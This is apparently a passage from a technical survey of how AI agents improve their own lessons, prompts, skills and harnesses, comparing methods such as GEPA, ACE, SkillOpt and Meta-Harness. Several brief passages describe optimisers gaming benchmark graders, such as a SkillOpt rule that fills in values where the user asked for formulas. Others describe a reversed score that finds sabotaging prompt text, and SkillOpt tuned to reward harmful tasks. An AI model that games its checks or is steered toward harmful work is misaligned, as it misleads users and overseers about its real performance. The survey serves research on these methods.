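ReasoningBank can make similar comparisons by having the agent attempt each task five times before writing lessons. With Flash, this raised overall success on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%. But it requires tasks that the agent can safely repeat, such as searching a shop rather than paying an invoice.

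### How a lucky success becomes a false rule

Even if the agent identifies the right action, it may apply the lesson too widely. Suppose a supplier has two unpaid invoices for 400 euros each, one from May and one from June. The bank records show one payment of 400 euros with no reference. The invoice agent guesses that it settles the June invoice, and the accountant approves the match. The agent then saves the rule "a payment without a reference settles the newest matching invoice".

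The company normally pays the oldest invoice first, but it skipped the May invoice because of a supplier dispute that the agent didn't know about. Once the dispute is over, the agent's rule will give the wrong answer whenever an older invoice has the same amount.

One success is weak evidence for a rule. Suppose one in ten of the rules an agent writes in this way is correct, and a false rule still picks the right invoice half the time. After one success, the probability that the rule is correct is

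*0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%*

After five successes, it is

*0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) = 78%*

The second figure assumes that the successes are independent. If the dispute lasts five months, the false rule may succeed five times for the same reason. To expose the error, the agent needs a case without a dispute.

The agent could also make the lesson too narrow. "The 400-euro payment in June settled the June invoice" is true but won't help with any other payment.

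### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that lessons often helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks where they only seemed to apply. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Their method, falsification-gated self-evolution (FGSE), therefore tests each lesson before keeping it.

The agent first writes the lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what to do, what should happen as a result, and how to check. In one example, when a user asks for a round-trip flight with specified dates, the agent should select "round trip" and enter both dates before searching, and a program checks the booking database.

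FGSE then has the agent attempt three groups of tasks with and without the lesson:

| Tasks | Number | Condition for keeping the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the lesson should help | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points |
| Tasks chosen to make the lesson fail | 16 | No more than 5% fail |
| Tasks the agent could already do | 16 | Average loss is no more than 1 point |

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the lesson has to pass every task in the second group. If it is useful but fails in a recognisable kind of situation, FGSE narrows its conditions once and tests it again. To expose the mistake in the invoice rule, the tests would need to include payments made when there was no dispute. The agent could then limit the rule to cases where the older invoice is in dispute.

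In one run, FGSE kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 others that had helped enough on the first group of tasks to pass a gate that measured only improvement. Those lessons failed on 22.8% of the tasks chosen to break them, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed 78.8% of tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Dynamic Cheatsheet completed 58.9%, and ACE, which revises an agent's instructions, completed 68.2%. FGSE still completed 75.8% without the second group of tasks, so most of its lead doesn't come from trying to make lessons fail.

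Those tests affected the quality of the saved lessons much more than the agent's success rate. Without them, the share of lessons that reduced performance on held-out tasks rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, while the success rate on WebArena fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%. An agent can therefore save more harmful lessons with little change in its average score.

Testing takes a lot of compute because each candidate lesson requires up to 80 attempts, 40 with the lesson and 40 without, and FGSE considers up to three candidates per episode. Testing also requires tasks with a reliable automatic check.

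### Keeping the evidence apart from the skills

A rejected change to a skill can still contain useful information. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three stores: the original trajectories, a wiki of recurring problems and solutions, and the skills the agent uses. One model call updates the wiki from the trajectories, and another uses the wiki to propose a change to one skill. The system keeps the change only if it beats the best score so far on a set of validation tasks. Otherwise, it restores the previous skills but keeps the wiki, with a record of the failed proposal.

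In ALFWorld, Qwen-3.6-27B first proposed a skill about acting towards a goal, which didn't improve the score. The wiki recorded the rejection and the underlying problem: the agent kept picking things up, examining them and putting them back. The next proposal had a more specific rule, never to return an item to where it came from, and it passed. Three rounds later, the model added a rule to perform each type of operation only once per item.

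Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared WikiSkill with three other ways of improving skills, using five models and five benchmarks. WikiSkill had the highest average score with every model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it raised the average from 49.5% to 68.1%, while the best alternative reached 56.1%. With Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model, the average rose from 26.2% to 38.5%, and the best alternative reached 35.2%.

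In a further test on four of the benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 40.4% without skills, 48.7% with skills developed without the wiki, and 63.7% with the full system. The version without the wiki also lacked the record of rejected proposals, so it's unclear how much of the last 15-point gain came from the wiki and how much from the record.

The acting agent doesn't read the wiki. When it could during practice, the final average fell to 60.9%, possibly because the agent solved problems with information from the wiki and so revealed less about what the skills lacked. Entries don't have to pass a test to be added to the wiki, so a false explanation can stay there and lead to further proposals, although any resulting skill still has to improve the validation score.

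### When a model judges its own work

WikiSkill compares answers with known correct ones, and FGSE uses automatic checks. When Tang, Gao and colleagues replaced those checks with a model's judgement, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, and success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 36.7%.

Reflexion had a similar weakness in programming, where GPT-4 wrote its own tests and stopped once its program passed them. Reflexion raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Much of the difference came from the quality of the tests. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed the tests on HumanEval were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The agent never reflected on those mistakes because its tests hadn't caught them.

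ReasoningBank seems to tolerate more errors from its judge, which was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly reversing correct verdicts. Success rates were similar with judges that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, and highest with a perfect judge.

However, a real judge's mistakes aren't random. The same model does the task and judges it, so if it misinterprets the request, it can approve the wrong answer every time. The agent may then save the same false lesson repeatedly.

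Judging errors also matter more on difficult tasks. Suppose a judge is right 72.7% of the time, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If the agent succeeds on half its tasks, about 73% of the attempts marked as successes really are successes. If it succeeds on only one task in ten, the figure is

*0.1 × 0.727 / (0.1 × 0.727 + 0.9 × 0.273) = 23%*

More than three-quarters of the "successful strategies" it saves would then come from failed attempts.

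## How are an agent's prompts and contexts optimised automatically?

ExpeL and ReasoningBank add lessons to an agent's prompt one at a time. A prompt optimiser searches for the text that gives the highest average score on a set of training tasks. In a simplified version of the definition that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) use in *GEPA*, the aim is to find

*p\* = arg maxₚ (1/n) Σᵢ μ(xᵢ, p)*

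with no more than *B* attempts at tasks. Here *p* is the prompt, *xᵢ* is one of *n* training tasks, and *μ* is the agent's score on that task, from 0 to 1.

Training a model's weights relies on the gradient, which gives the change in error for a small change in each weight. Prompts have no such gradient because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Trying every prompt is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Optimisers therefore use a language model to generate plausible prompts and then test them.

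APE, from 2022, shows a model examples of inputs and correct outputs, asks for instructions that would produce those outputs, and keeps the instructions that score best. OPRO, from 2023, also shows the model earlier instructions with their scores, so new proposals can build on them. A model can't tell from a score alone what went wrong, so in TextGrad, from 2024, a model criticises the final answer, then works backwards and criticises each piece of text that contributed to it. These criticisms take the place of gradients, although they are a model's opinions rather than calculations.

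### Separating the program from its prompts

Many agents use several prompts. For example, a system that answers questions from Wikipedia might search once, summarise the results, write a second search query and then answer. A developer who writes all the prompts by hand may have to rewrite each one when the model changes.

DSPy, a framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces hand-written prompts with modules that an optimiser can adjust, as *Context Engineering* (2026) explains. The developer specifies what each module receives and returns, and writes ordinary code to connect the modules. In a program that searches twice, for example, the module for the second search receives the question and a summary of the first results, and returns a query. DSPy turns this specification into a one-sentence starting prompt. An optimiser can then improve the prompt without changing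 the code, unlike methods that search over whole workflows.

MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser for DSPy programs, chooses both instructions and worked examples. It gets the examples from successful runs of the program on training tasks. On its heaviest setting, it prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each module, giving 324 combinations for one module and 104,976 for two. It tests some of these and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which to test next, favouring instructions and example sets that have appeared in high-scoring combinations. This search finds combinations that work without identifying why others fail.

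### How GEPA improves a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses the agent's trajectories to work out what to change. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a selection set, which it uses to compare prompts. It then repeats these steps:

1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidates. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts for the program.
2. It runs the parent on a few feedback tasks, usually three, and records the trajectories, scores and any written feedback. In the Wikipedia system, the feedback lists the relevant articles that the agent hasn't found yet.
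3. It picks one module. A language model reads that module's prompt and the records, works out what went right or wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same tasks and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

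In the Wikipedia system, the starting prompt for the second search listed only the inputs and the output. GEPA's final version explained that the first search often covers only one of the things the question involves, so the second should look for what is missing. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

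### Why the best prompt isn't always the best parent

Choosing the candidate with the highest average as the parent can leave the search stuck. Suppose GEPA has three prompts for the invoice agent, and the table shows the percentage of payments that the agent handles correctly with each.

| Prompt | Single payments | Combined payments | Credit notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 |
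| B | 80 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 90 | 40 |

An optimiser that always picks the prompt with the best average will keep revising A, even if none of the revisions handles credit notes. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one task, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every task. It therefore keeps C, which has the worst average, and stops using B as a parent. A leads on two tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. If a revision of C matched payments as well as A does, its average would be (90 + 80 + 90) / 3, or about 87.

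Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to revise with two other rules on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score was 61.3 with GEPA's rule, 54.9 when the optimiser always revised the best candidate, and 54.0 when it chose among the best four. The starting prompts averaged 48.8.

GEPA's optional merge step combines two candidates that have improved different modules. It raised GEPA's average score slightly with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B.

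### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark. MIPROv2 had roughly the same budget as GEPA. The table shows scores with Qwen3 8B.

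| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Fact-checking | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
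| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure, that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, comes from the instruction-following benchmark, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over its whole run, GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO on average.

GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where written advice may be less useful than practice. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so a better-tuned version might narrow GEPA's lead. Most of the GRPO runs trained a low-rank adapter, but GEPA had a similar lead on a version of the fact-checking task when GRPO trained all the weights.

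GPT-4.1 Mini's average rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini without any changes, raising its average to 62.0.

### Context collapse

GEPA's prompts are much shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain worked examples. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that agents often need more detail. They describe a "brevity bias", in which optimisers drift towards short, general advice and leave out facts about particular tools or common mistakes.

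Detail can also disappear all at once, which Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, with a model rewriting all the accumulated notes at each step. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% scored by an agent without notes.

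### Small changes instead of rewriting

Their method, ACE, stores the notes as a list of separate items so that a model never has to rewrite everything. Each item has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often it has helped or done harm. Three roles maintain the list:

- The generator attempts a task using the notes and marks which items were useful or misleading.
- The reflector reads the trajectory and works out what the agent should learn from it.
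- The curator turns these lessons into a few new or revised items.

Ordinary code then adds the items to the list and leaves the rest unchanged. ACE also compares the items' embeddings to find and remove duplicates, either after each update or when the list no longer fits in the context window. In the invoice agent, a new lesson about one supplier's credit notes would add or change one line without affecting the advice about other suppliers.

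The table shows average scores with DeepSeek-V3.1 used for all three roles. The notes came from training tasks and stayed fixed during the test. The finance tasks involved labelling terms in financial documents and doing calculations.

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| MIPROv2 | Not tested | 70.9 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
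| ACE, with correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |

Most of ACE's benefit came from editing individual items in its notes. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the average score was 53.3 without ACE, 56.9 when ACE rewrote all its notes, and 70.3 when it edited individual items. This comparison is stronger evidence against rewriting all the notes than the collapse at step 60, which happened in a single run.

With one pass through the AppWorld training tasks, ACE also used about a fifth as many input tokens as GEPA during training, mainly because it doesn't test each new version on a selection set. After training, its longer notes roughly doubled the input tokens per task, although caching can make repeated text much cheaper.

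ACE can reduce accuracy when it has no reliable feedback. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, so ACE learns almost as much without the correct answers as with them. Labelling financial terms provides no such signal. When ACE updated its notes during that test without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

Lessons must also apply to later tasks to be useful. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, found no consistent benefit from ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use than AppWorld. AppWorld's tasks are related and repeatedly use the same interfaces, so lessons are easier to reuse.

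### SkillOpt

ACE adds items without first checking that they improve results. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests every change to a skill document before keeping it.

In SkillOpt, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, typically 40. A second model, the optimiser, reviews the successes and failures in small groups and proposes adding, deleting or replacing sentences in the agent's document. SkillOpt combines these proposals and keeps the most promising, up to four at first and fewer later, so that each version stays close to the last. The agent then tries the new document on a separate set of selection tasks, and SkillOpt accepts it only if it scores strictly higher than the current one.

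SkillOpt keeps a record of rejected changes and shows it to the optimiser, which can then avoid repeating them. After each pass through the training tasks, the optimiser also compares the old and new documents on the same tasks and writes longer-term advice in a protected section. In an ablation on spreadsheet tasks, removing the record of rejected changes lowered the score from 77.5 to 72.9. Removing the longer-term advice and the optimiser's own notes on which changes had worked lowered it to 55.0.

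Because the selection tasks guide the choice of document, Yang and colleagues measured the result on other tasks. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.8 without a skill, 73.4 with GEPA, 73.7 with skills written by experts and 82.3 with SkillOpt. More than half of SkillOpt's lead over the experts came from one mathematics benchmark, where it scored 66.9 and the expert's skill scored 38.4. SkillOpt was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness they tested.

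The final documents contained 379 to 1,995 tokens, after one to four accepted updates. The paper attributes a gain of 39 points on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, to a single update. That figure compares the final skill with no skill, but the optimisation started from a short skill. The paper's token counts for this run, 20.8 million in total and 1.1 million per point gained, imply a gain of about 19 points.

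### What the optimiser needs

An optimiser improves whatever the score measures. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's score so that it searched for prompts that lowered performance. It found one that added trivia about honey and the Nile to an ordinary instruction, which cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) used SkillOpt with a score that rewarded completing harmful tasks, which let SkillOpt's gate accept changes that made the agent better at them.

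Optimising a prompt for a benchmark's grader can produce rules that users wouldn't want. One of SkillOpt's spreadsheet rules requires the agent to enter calculated values even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader reads the values in the cells. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet that updates itself would consider this a mistake. Scores can also be wrong. Hu examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed and found problems with the benchmark in all of them, but faults in the agent in only 35. The tasks were selected for their high failure rates, so they don't show how common such problems are in the whole benchmark.

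The training tasks also have to resemble the agent's later work, or the optimiser may adopt something like the invoice agent's 20-euro rule.

Finally, testing prompts takes many attempts. In the HotpotQA experiment, GEPA used six attempts to try a new prompt, three with the old version and three with the new. If the prompt passed, testing it on the selection set took another 300. The experiment's 6,871 attempts were therefore enough for only about 21 accepted prompts. A smaller selection set would have allowed more prompts but made comparisons between them less reliable.

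### Gains that shrink on new tasks

A prompt's score on the tasks used to select it often overstates the improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose a prompt with GEPA and 500 others to test it. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) made the same comparison for 17 optimised prompts, and *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did so for GEPA and SkillOpt with two models. The table shows the changes in score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

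| Experiment | Selection tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent with GEPA | +20.2 | +7.9 |
| Average of 17 optimised prompts | +7.9 | +5.2 |
| Wikipedia questions with SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |

The last row shows the worst reversal among the eight runs in that study. Overfitting can be even more severe with little training data. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA optimised using 30 training examples scored 34.0% on new questions, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt.

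*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA, SkillOpt and a related method on longer jobs, such as repairing a computer system or running a business workflow. Optimisation started from a hand-written skill that told the agent to check its work before finishing. The 16 optimised skills raised the success rate by only 0.1 points on average, with individual changes from −11.1 to +6.4 points. The optimised skills had shown gains on the tasks used to select them, but picking the highest of several noisy scores on 30 or fewer tasks can produce such gains even if every candidate is identical.

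The quality of the starting text probably explains part of the difference from the earlier, more favourable results. When Zhou and colleagues started from a three-word skill instead, GEPA and SkillOpt raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate on business workflows by 19.4 and 18.3 points, but only to the level they had reached from the hand-written skill. In a similar case in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA returned a hand-tuned prompt unchanged after ten hours, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its own proposed changes.

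The optimised skills in the study by Zhou and colleagues also made the agent read about 16% more input tokens. About half of the added rules told it to check its work again, which led to extra turns, and the harness sent the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If the fixed part of the prompt has *F* tokens and each turn adds *h*, the total for *R* turns is

*X = RF + hR(R − 1)/2*

With *F* = 10,000 and *h* = 1,000, a task takes 390,000 input tokens over 20 turns and 451,000 over 22, so 10% more turns means 16% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, changes in the number of turns explained 93% of the variation in the cost of individual edits, while changes in the skill's length explained only 10%. Limiting a skill's length would therefore do little to control its cost, so Zhou and colleagues recommend that optimisers weigh the extra turns an edit causes against any improvement in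 the score.

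## How do programs search for better agent designs?

GEPA and SkillOpt change the text an agent reads but not its code. Other programs also search over the code, including how often and in what order the agent calls a model, which tools it uses, and what it keeps between calls. The search program is separate from the agent and usually stays the same during the search, whereas some agents rewrite their own code.

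### The parts of a search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, divide the search for better agent designs into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can express. The search algorithm proposes which design to try next. The evaluation function scores each design, usually by its success rate on a set of validation tasks.

Some methods describe an agent as a graph, where each node is a model call with its own prompt and each edge shows where a call's output goes. In the invoice agent, one node might match payments and the next might check the matches. A simple graph can't easily express "repeat the check until nothing changes" or "read the supplier's emails only if an invoice is left over". Code can express both, and in principle any agent. As in prompt optimisation, a language model proposes the candidate designs.

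### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues introduced a method called Meta Agent Search. They tried it on puzzles from ARC, in which the agent has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Each iteration has four steps:

1. GPT-4, acting as the meta agent, reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores. The archive starts with well-known designs, such as one that reasons through a problem several times and combines the answers.
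2. It describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function. A framework of less than 100 lines supplies basic operations such as calling a model. GPT-4 then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. The program runs the agent five times on 20 validation puzzles. If the code fails, GPT-4 has up to five chances to repair it.
4. The agent goes into the archive with its score.

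Weak designs stay in the archive because they may contain useful ideas. The best ARC agent combined three ways of giving feedback on draft answers, which had first appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12.

The table shows scores on held-out questions in four other areas, with GPT-3.5 running the agents.

| Area | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
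| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions on many subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in the last two rows are within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of those questions, and a better design can't supply it.

### AFlow's tree search

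*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the archive with a tree. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and its branches are revisions of that workflow. The method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which branch to explore next.

In each round, AFlow first selects a workflow to revise. It chooses among the highest-scoring workflows and the blank one it started from, with probability

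*P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − sₘₐₓ)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − sₘₐₓ))*

Here *n* is the number of workflows to choose from, *sᵢ* is the score of workflow *i*, and *sₘₐₓ* is the highest score. The first term gives every workflow a chance of being chosen, and the second favours high scores. Suppose three workflows score 93%, 91% and 88%. With the paper's settings of *λ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.4, and with scores in percentage points, the probabilities of choosing them are about 57%, 29% and 14%.

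Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes one change to the selected workflow, such as rewording a prompt or adding a vote among several answers. AFlow tests the new version five times on the validation problems and records the change and its effect with the parent workflow. If the model revises the same parent again, AFlow gives the model this history. In a search on school mathematics problems, for example, AFlow recorded that accuracy fell after one change added a review step that altered answers without working them out again.

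With GPT-4o mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-designed method and 72.8 for a single call to the model. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2 in the same comparison, so even a long search can produce an agent that does worse than a single call. The best design also depends on the model. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7 with a workflow that AFlow found using GPT-4o mini, but 90.8 with one that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5. *HarnessFlow* (2026) extends tree search from workflows to whole harnesses.

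AFlow uses one workflow for every question in a benchmark. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes MAS-GPT, which instead trains a model to write a new multi-agent system for each query. *Turbo Harness* (2026) also adapts the design to each task, because tasks differ in difficulty. A short loop of editing and testing is enough for an easy coding task, but a hard one may need special tools or more checks.

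### Meta-Harness

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods give the proposing model too little information. A decision about what to store in memory may cause a failure many steps later, and a score or short summary will not show the connection.

In Meta-Harness, the proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6. It can read a folder for each earlier candidate with the source code, scores and full trajectories, including prompts, tool calls and model outputs. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of these records, far more than fits in a context window, so the agent searches the files with command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

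The proposer may rewrite the whole harness, a single Python program that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of steps. It can't change the model's weights or see the final test results. For a coding benchmark, the instructions reproduced in Open Skill Index's *meta-harness-terminal-bench-2* let it add tools, replace any method and change how the agent calls the model, as long as the result still works with the benchmark's software. They also tell it to favor general rules, such as reading evaluation scripts before submitting, over rules for one task.

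The outer program does little more than check that each candidate runs, score it and save the records. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in a few hours. In one run, the first two candidates each changed both the code and the prompt, and did worse than the original. The proposer identified the prompt changes as a possible cause, tested the code changes separately, and eventually found that adding to the harness was safer than altering it.

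Access to the trajectories made a large difference. In a text-classification experiment, the best candidate scored 56.7% with full access, 41.3% when the proposer received only code and scores, and 38.7% when it also received written summaries. GEPA reached 40.2% in the same setting.

| Test | Simple baseline | Strongest alternative | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 27.4 | 40.9 | 48.6 |
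| Text classification, nine new datasets | 67.0 | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| Olympiad mathematics, average of five models | 34.1 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

ACE is the strongest alternative in the first two rows. Meta-Harness also used less than a quarter as many context tokens as ACE on the first three datasets. In mathematics, the harness retrieves similar solved problems, and an ordinary retrieval method achieved most of the gain.

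The TerminalBench-2 results are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues used all 89 of the benchmark's command-line tasks for both the search and the final score. They checked the harnesses for text copied from particular tasks, but that wouldn't catch more general overfitting to the benchmark. With Opus 4.6, the gain over the best starting harness was 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks.

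### Harness²: a new design for each task

These searches need tasks with known answers or automatic tests, which an agent at work often lacks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness²*, published by researchers at Google and Northwestern University in October, describe a method that revises the harness for each new task by comparing several attempts at it:

1. The agent attempts the task with the standard harness.
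2. A model reads the attempt and writes two revised harnesses. One addresses general weaknesses, such as poor planning, and the other adds knowledge or procedures for the subject.
3. The agent attempts the same task with each revision.
4. The model compares all the attempts, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and runs the agent with the result.

In one case, the agent had to prepare a memo from several files. It never compared figures across the files or reopened the memo to check it, and scored 43.1. One revision required it to list its inputs, trace each figure to a source and check the finished files. The other added instructions for reconciling schedules and budgets. The harness that combined both revisions scored 77.8.

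A larger version of the method runs each step five times in parallel, for 20 attempts instead of four, and a model then chooses the best final output. The table shows average scores with the OpenCode harness before any revision, after the basic method, and after the larger version.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy-Bench (code, web and office work) | 72.4 → 77.5 → 80.8 | 64.2 → 75.7 → 79.6 |
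| JobBench (professional tasks) | 31.5 → 36.0 → 39.0 | 20.6 → 24.2 → 28.4 |
| LAB (legal work) | 79.9 → 81.9 → 84.5 | 59.6 → 71.4 → 78.1 |

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the revisions in these experiments. But all five models tested also improved when they revised their own harnesses.

The next task starts again from the standard harness, but the reviser keeps a library of earlier harnesses and lessons about which changes worked. The improving program therefore changes a little between tasks, although its instructions and decision rule stay fixed. Without the library, Gemini's gain from the basic method fell from 5.1 to 2.0 points on WorkBuddy-Bench and from 4.5 to 2.7 on JobBench.

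The model also needs to see the attempts. When it revised the harness without seeing any attempts or using the library, the score on coding tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2. However, comparing attempts shows only what a revision changed, not whether the answer is right, so a mistake the agent makes every time will remain.

### Is searching better than trying again?

Harness² makes at least four attempts at each task, so repeated attempts alone might produce some of its gain. The main experiments don't compare it with the best output from the same number of runs of the standard harness.

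Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for other search methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks, and allowed each method five attempts per task. The table shows the average success rate of three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
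| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| One harness for all tasks, revised between rounds | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| A separate harness for each task, revised between attempts | 71.8 | 75.5 |

In the first column, the model had to judge its own work. In the second, the benchmark's tests gave feedback and identified successful attempts. The second setup favours separate attempts, because only one of the five has to succeed, while the shared harness had only one final attempt. When any success in five attempts counted for the shared harness too, its score rose to 79.0, still below 82.0.

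The comparison also counts the whole search against the harness, even though people could reuse the harness. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 attempts. If the new harness did as well in one attempt as the old one did in five, it would save four attempts per task. After 112 tasks, it would have saved more attempts than the search used, ignoring the work of writing the revisions. But the saving depends on the harness working on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found only limited benefits on tasks outside the search.

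Searching helped more in long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. With the same budget, revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench.

In a smaller comparison, *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between a searched harness and either an optimised prompt or the original harness. Agents with the same budget succeeded on 65.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the searched harness and 64.2% with either alternative.

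### Designs that fit only one benchmark

Some harnesses found by search work on new tasks. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) reports that an open model met 80.1% of the criteria on held-out LAB tasks after a harness search, up from 63.4%. The model completed 5.0% of those tasks in full, up from none.

But tasks from one benchmark have similar formats and graders. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on 120 LAB tasks, then tested the resulting harnesses on 40 other LAB tasks and three different benchmarks of professional work. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout.

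| Method | LAB tasks used in the search | Other LAB tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved on the other LAB tasks, so the harnesses had not merely memorised answers. But most of what they learned was specific to LAB, and two did worse than the original harness outside LAB.

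### How RRSI limits and prunes changes

RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, may edit any part of the harness but restricts how the search responds to scores. Like SkillOpt, it keeps a record of failed ideas and allows fewer separate edits per proposal as the search goes on. In round *t* of *T*, the limit on edits, rounded to a whole number, is

*bₜ = bₘᵢₙ + (bₘₐₓ − bₘᵢₙ) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))*

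RRSI gradually lowers the number of edits each proposal can make. If the limit falls from five edits to one over 20 rounds, for example, it is three at the halfway point. Early proposals can combine several changes, while later ones make fewer, so it is easier to tell which edit caused an improvement. If progress stalls, RRSI reserves some edits for parts of the harness that the search hasn't tried changing.

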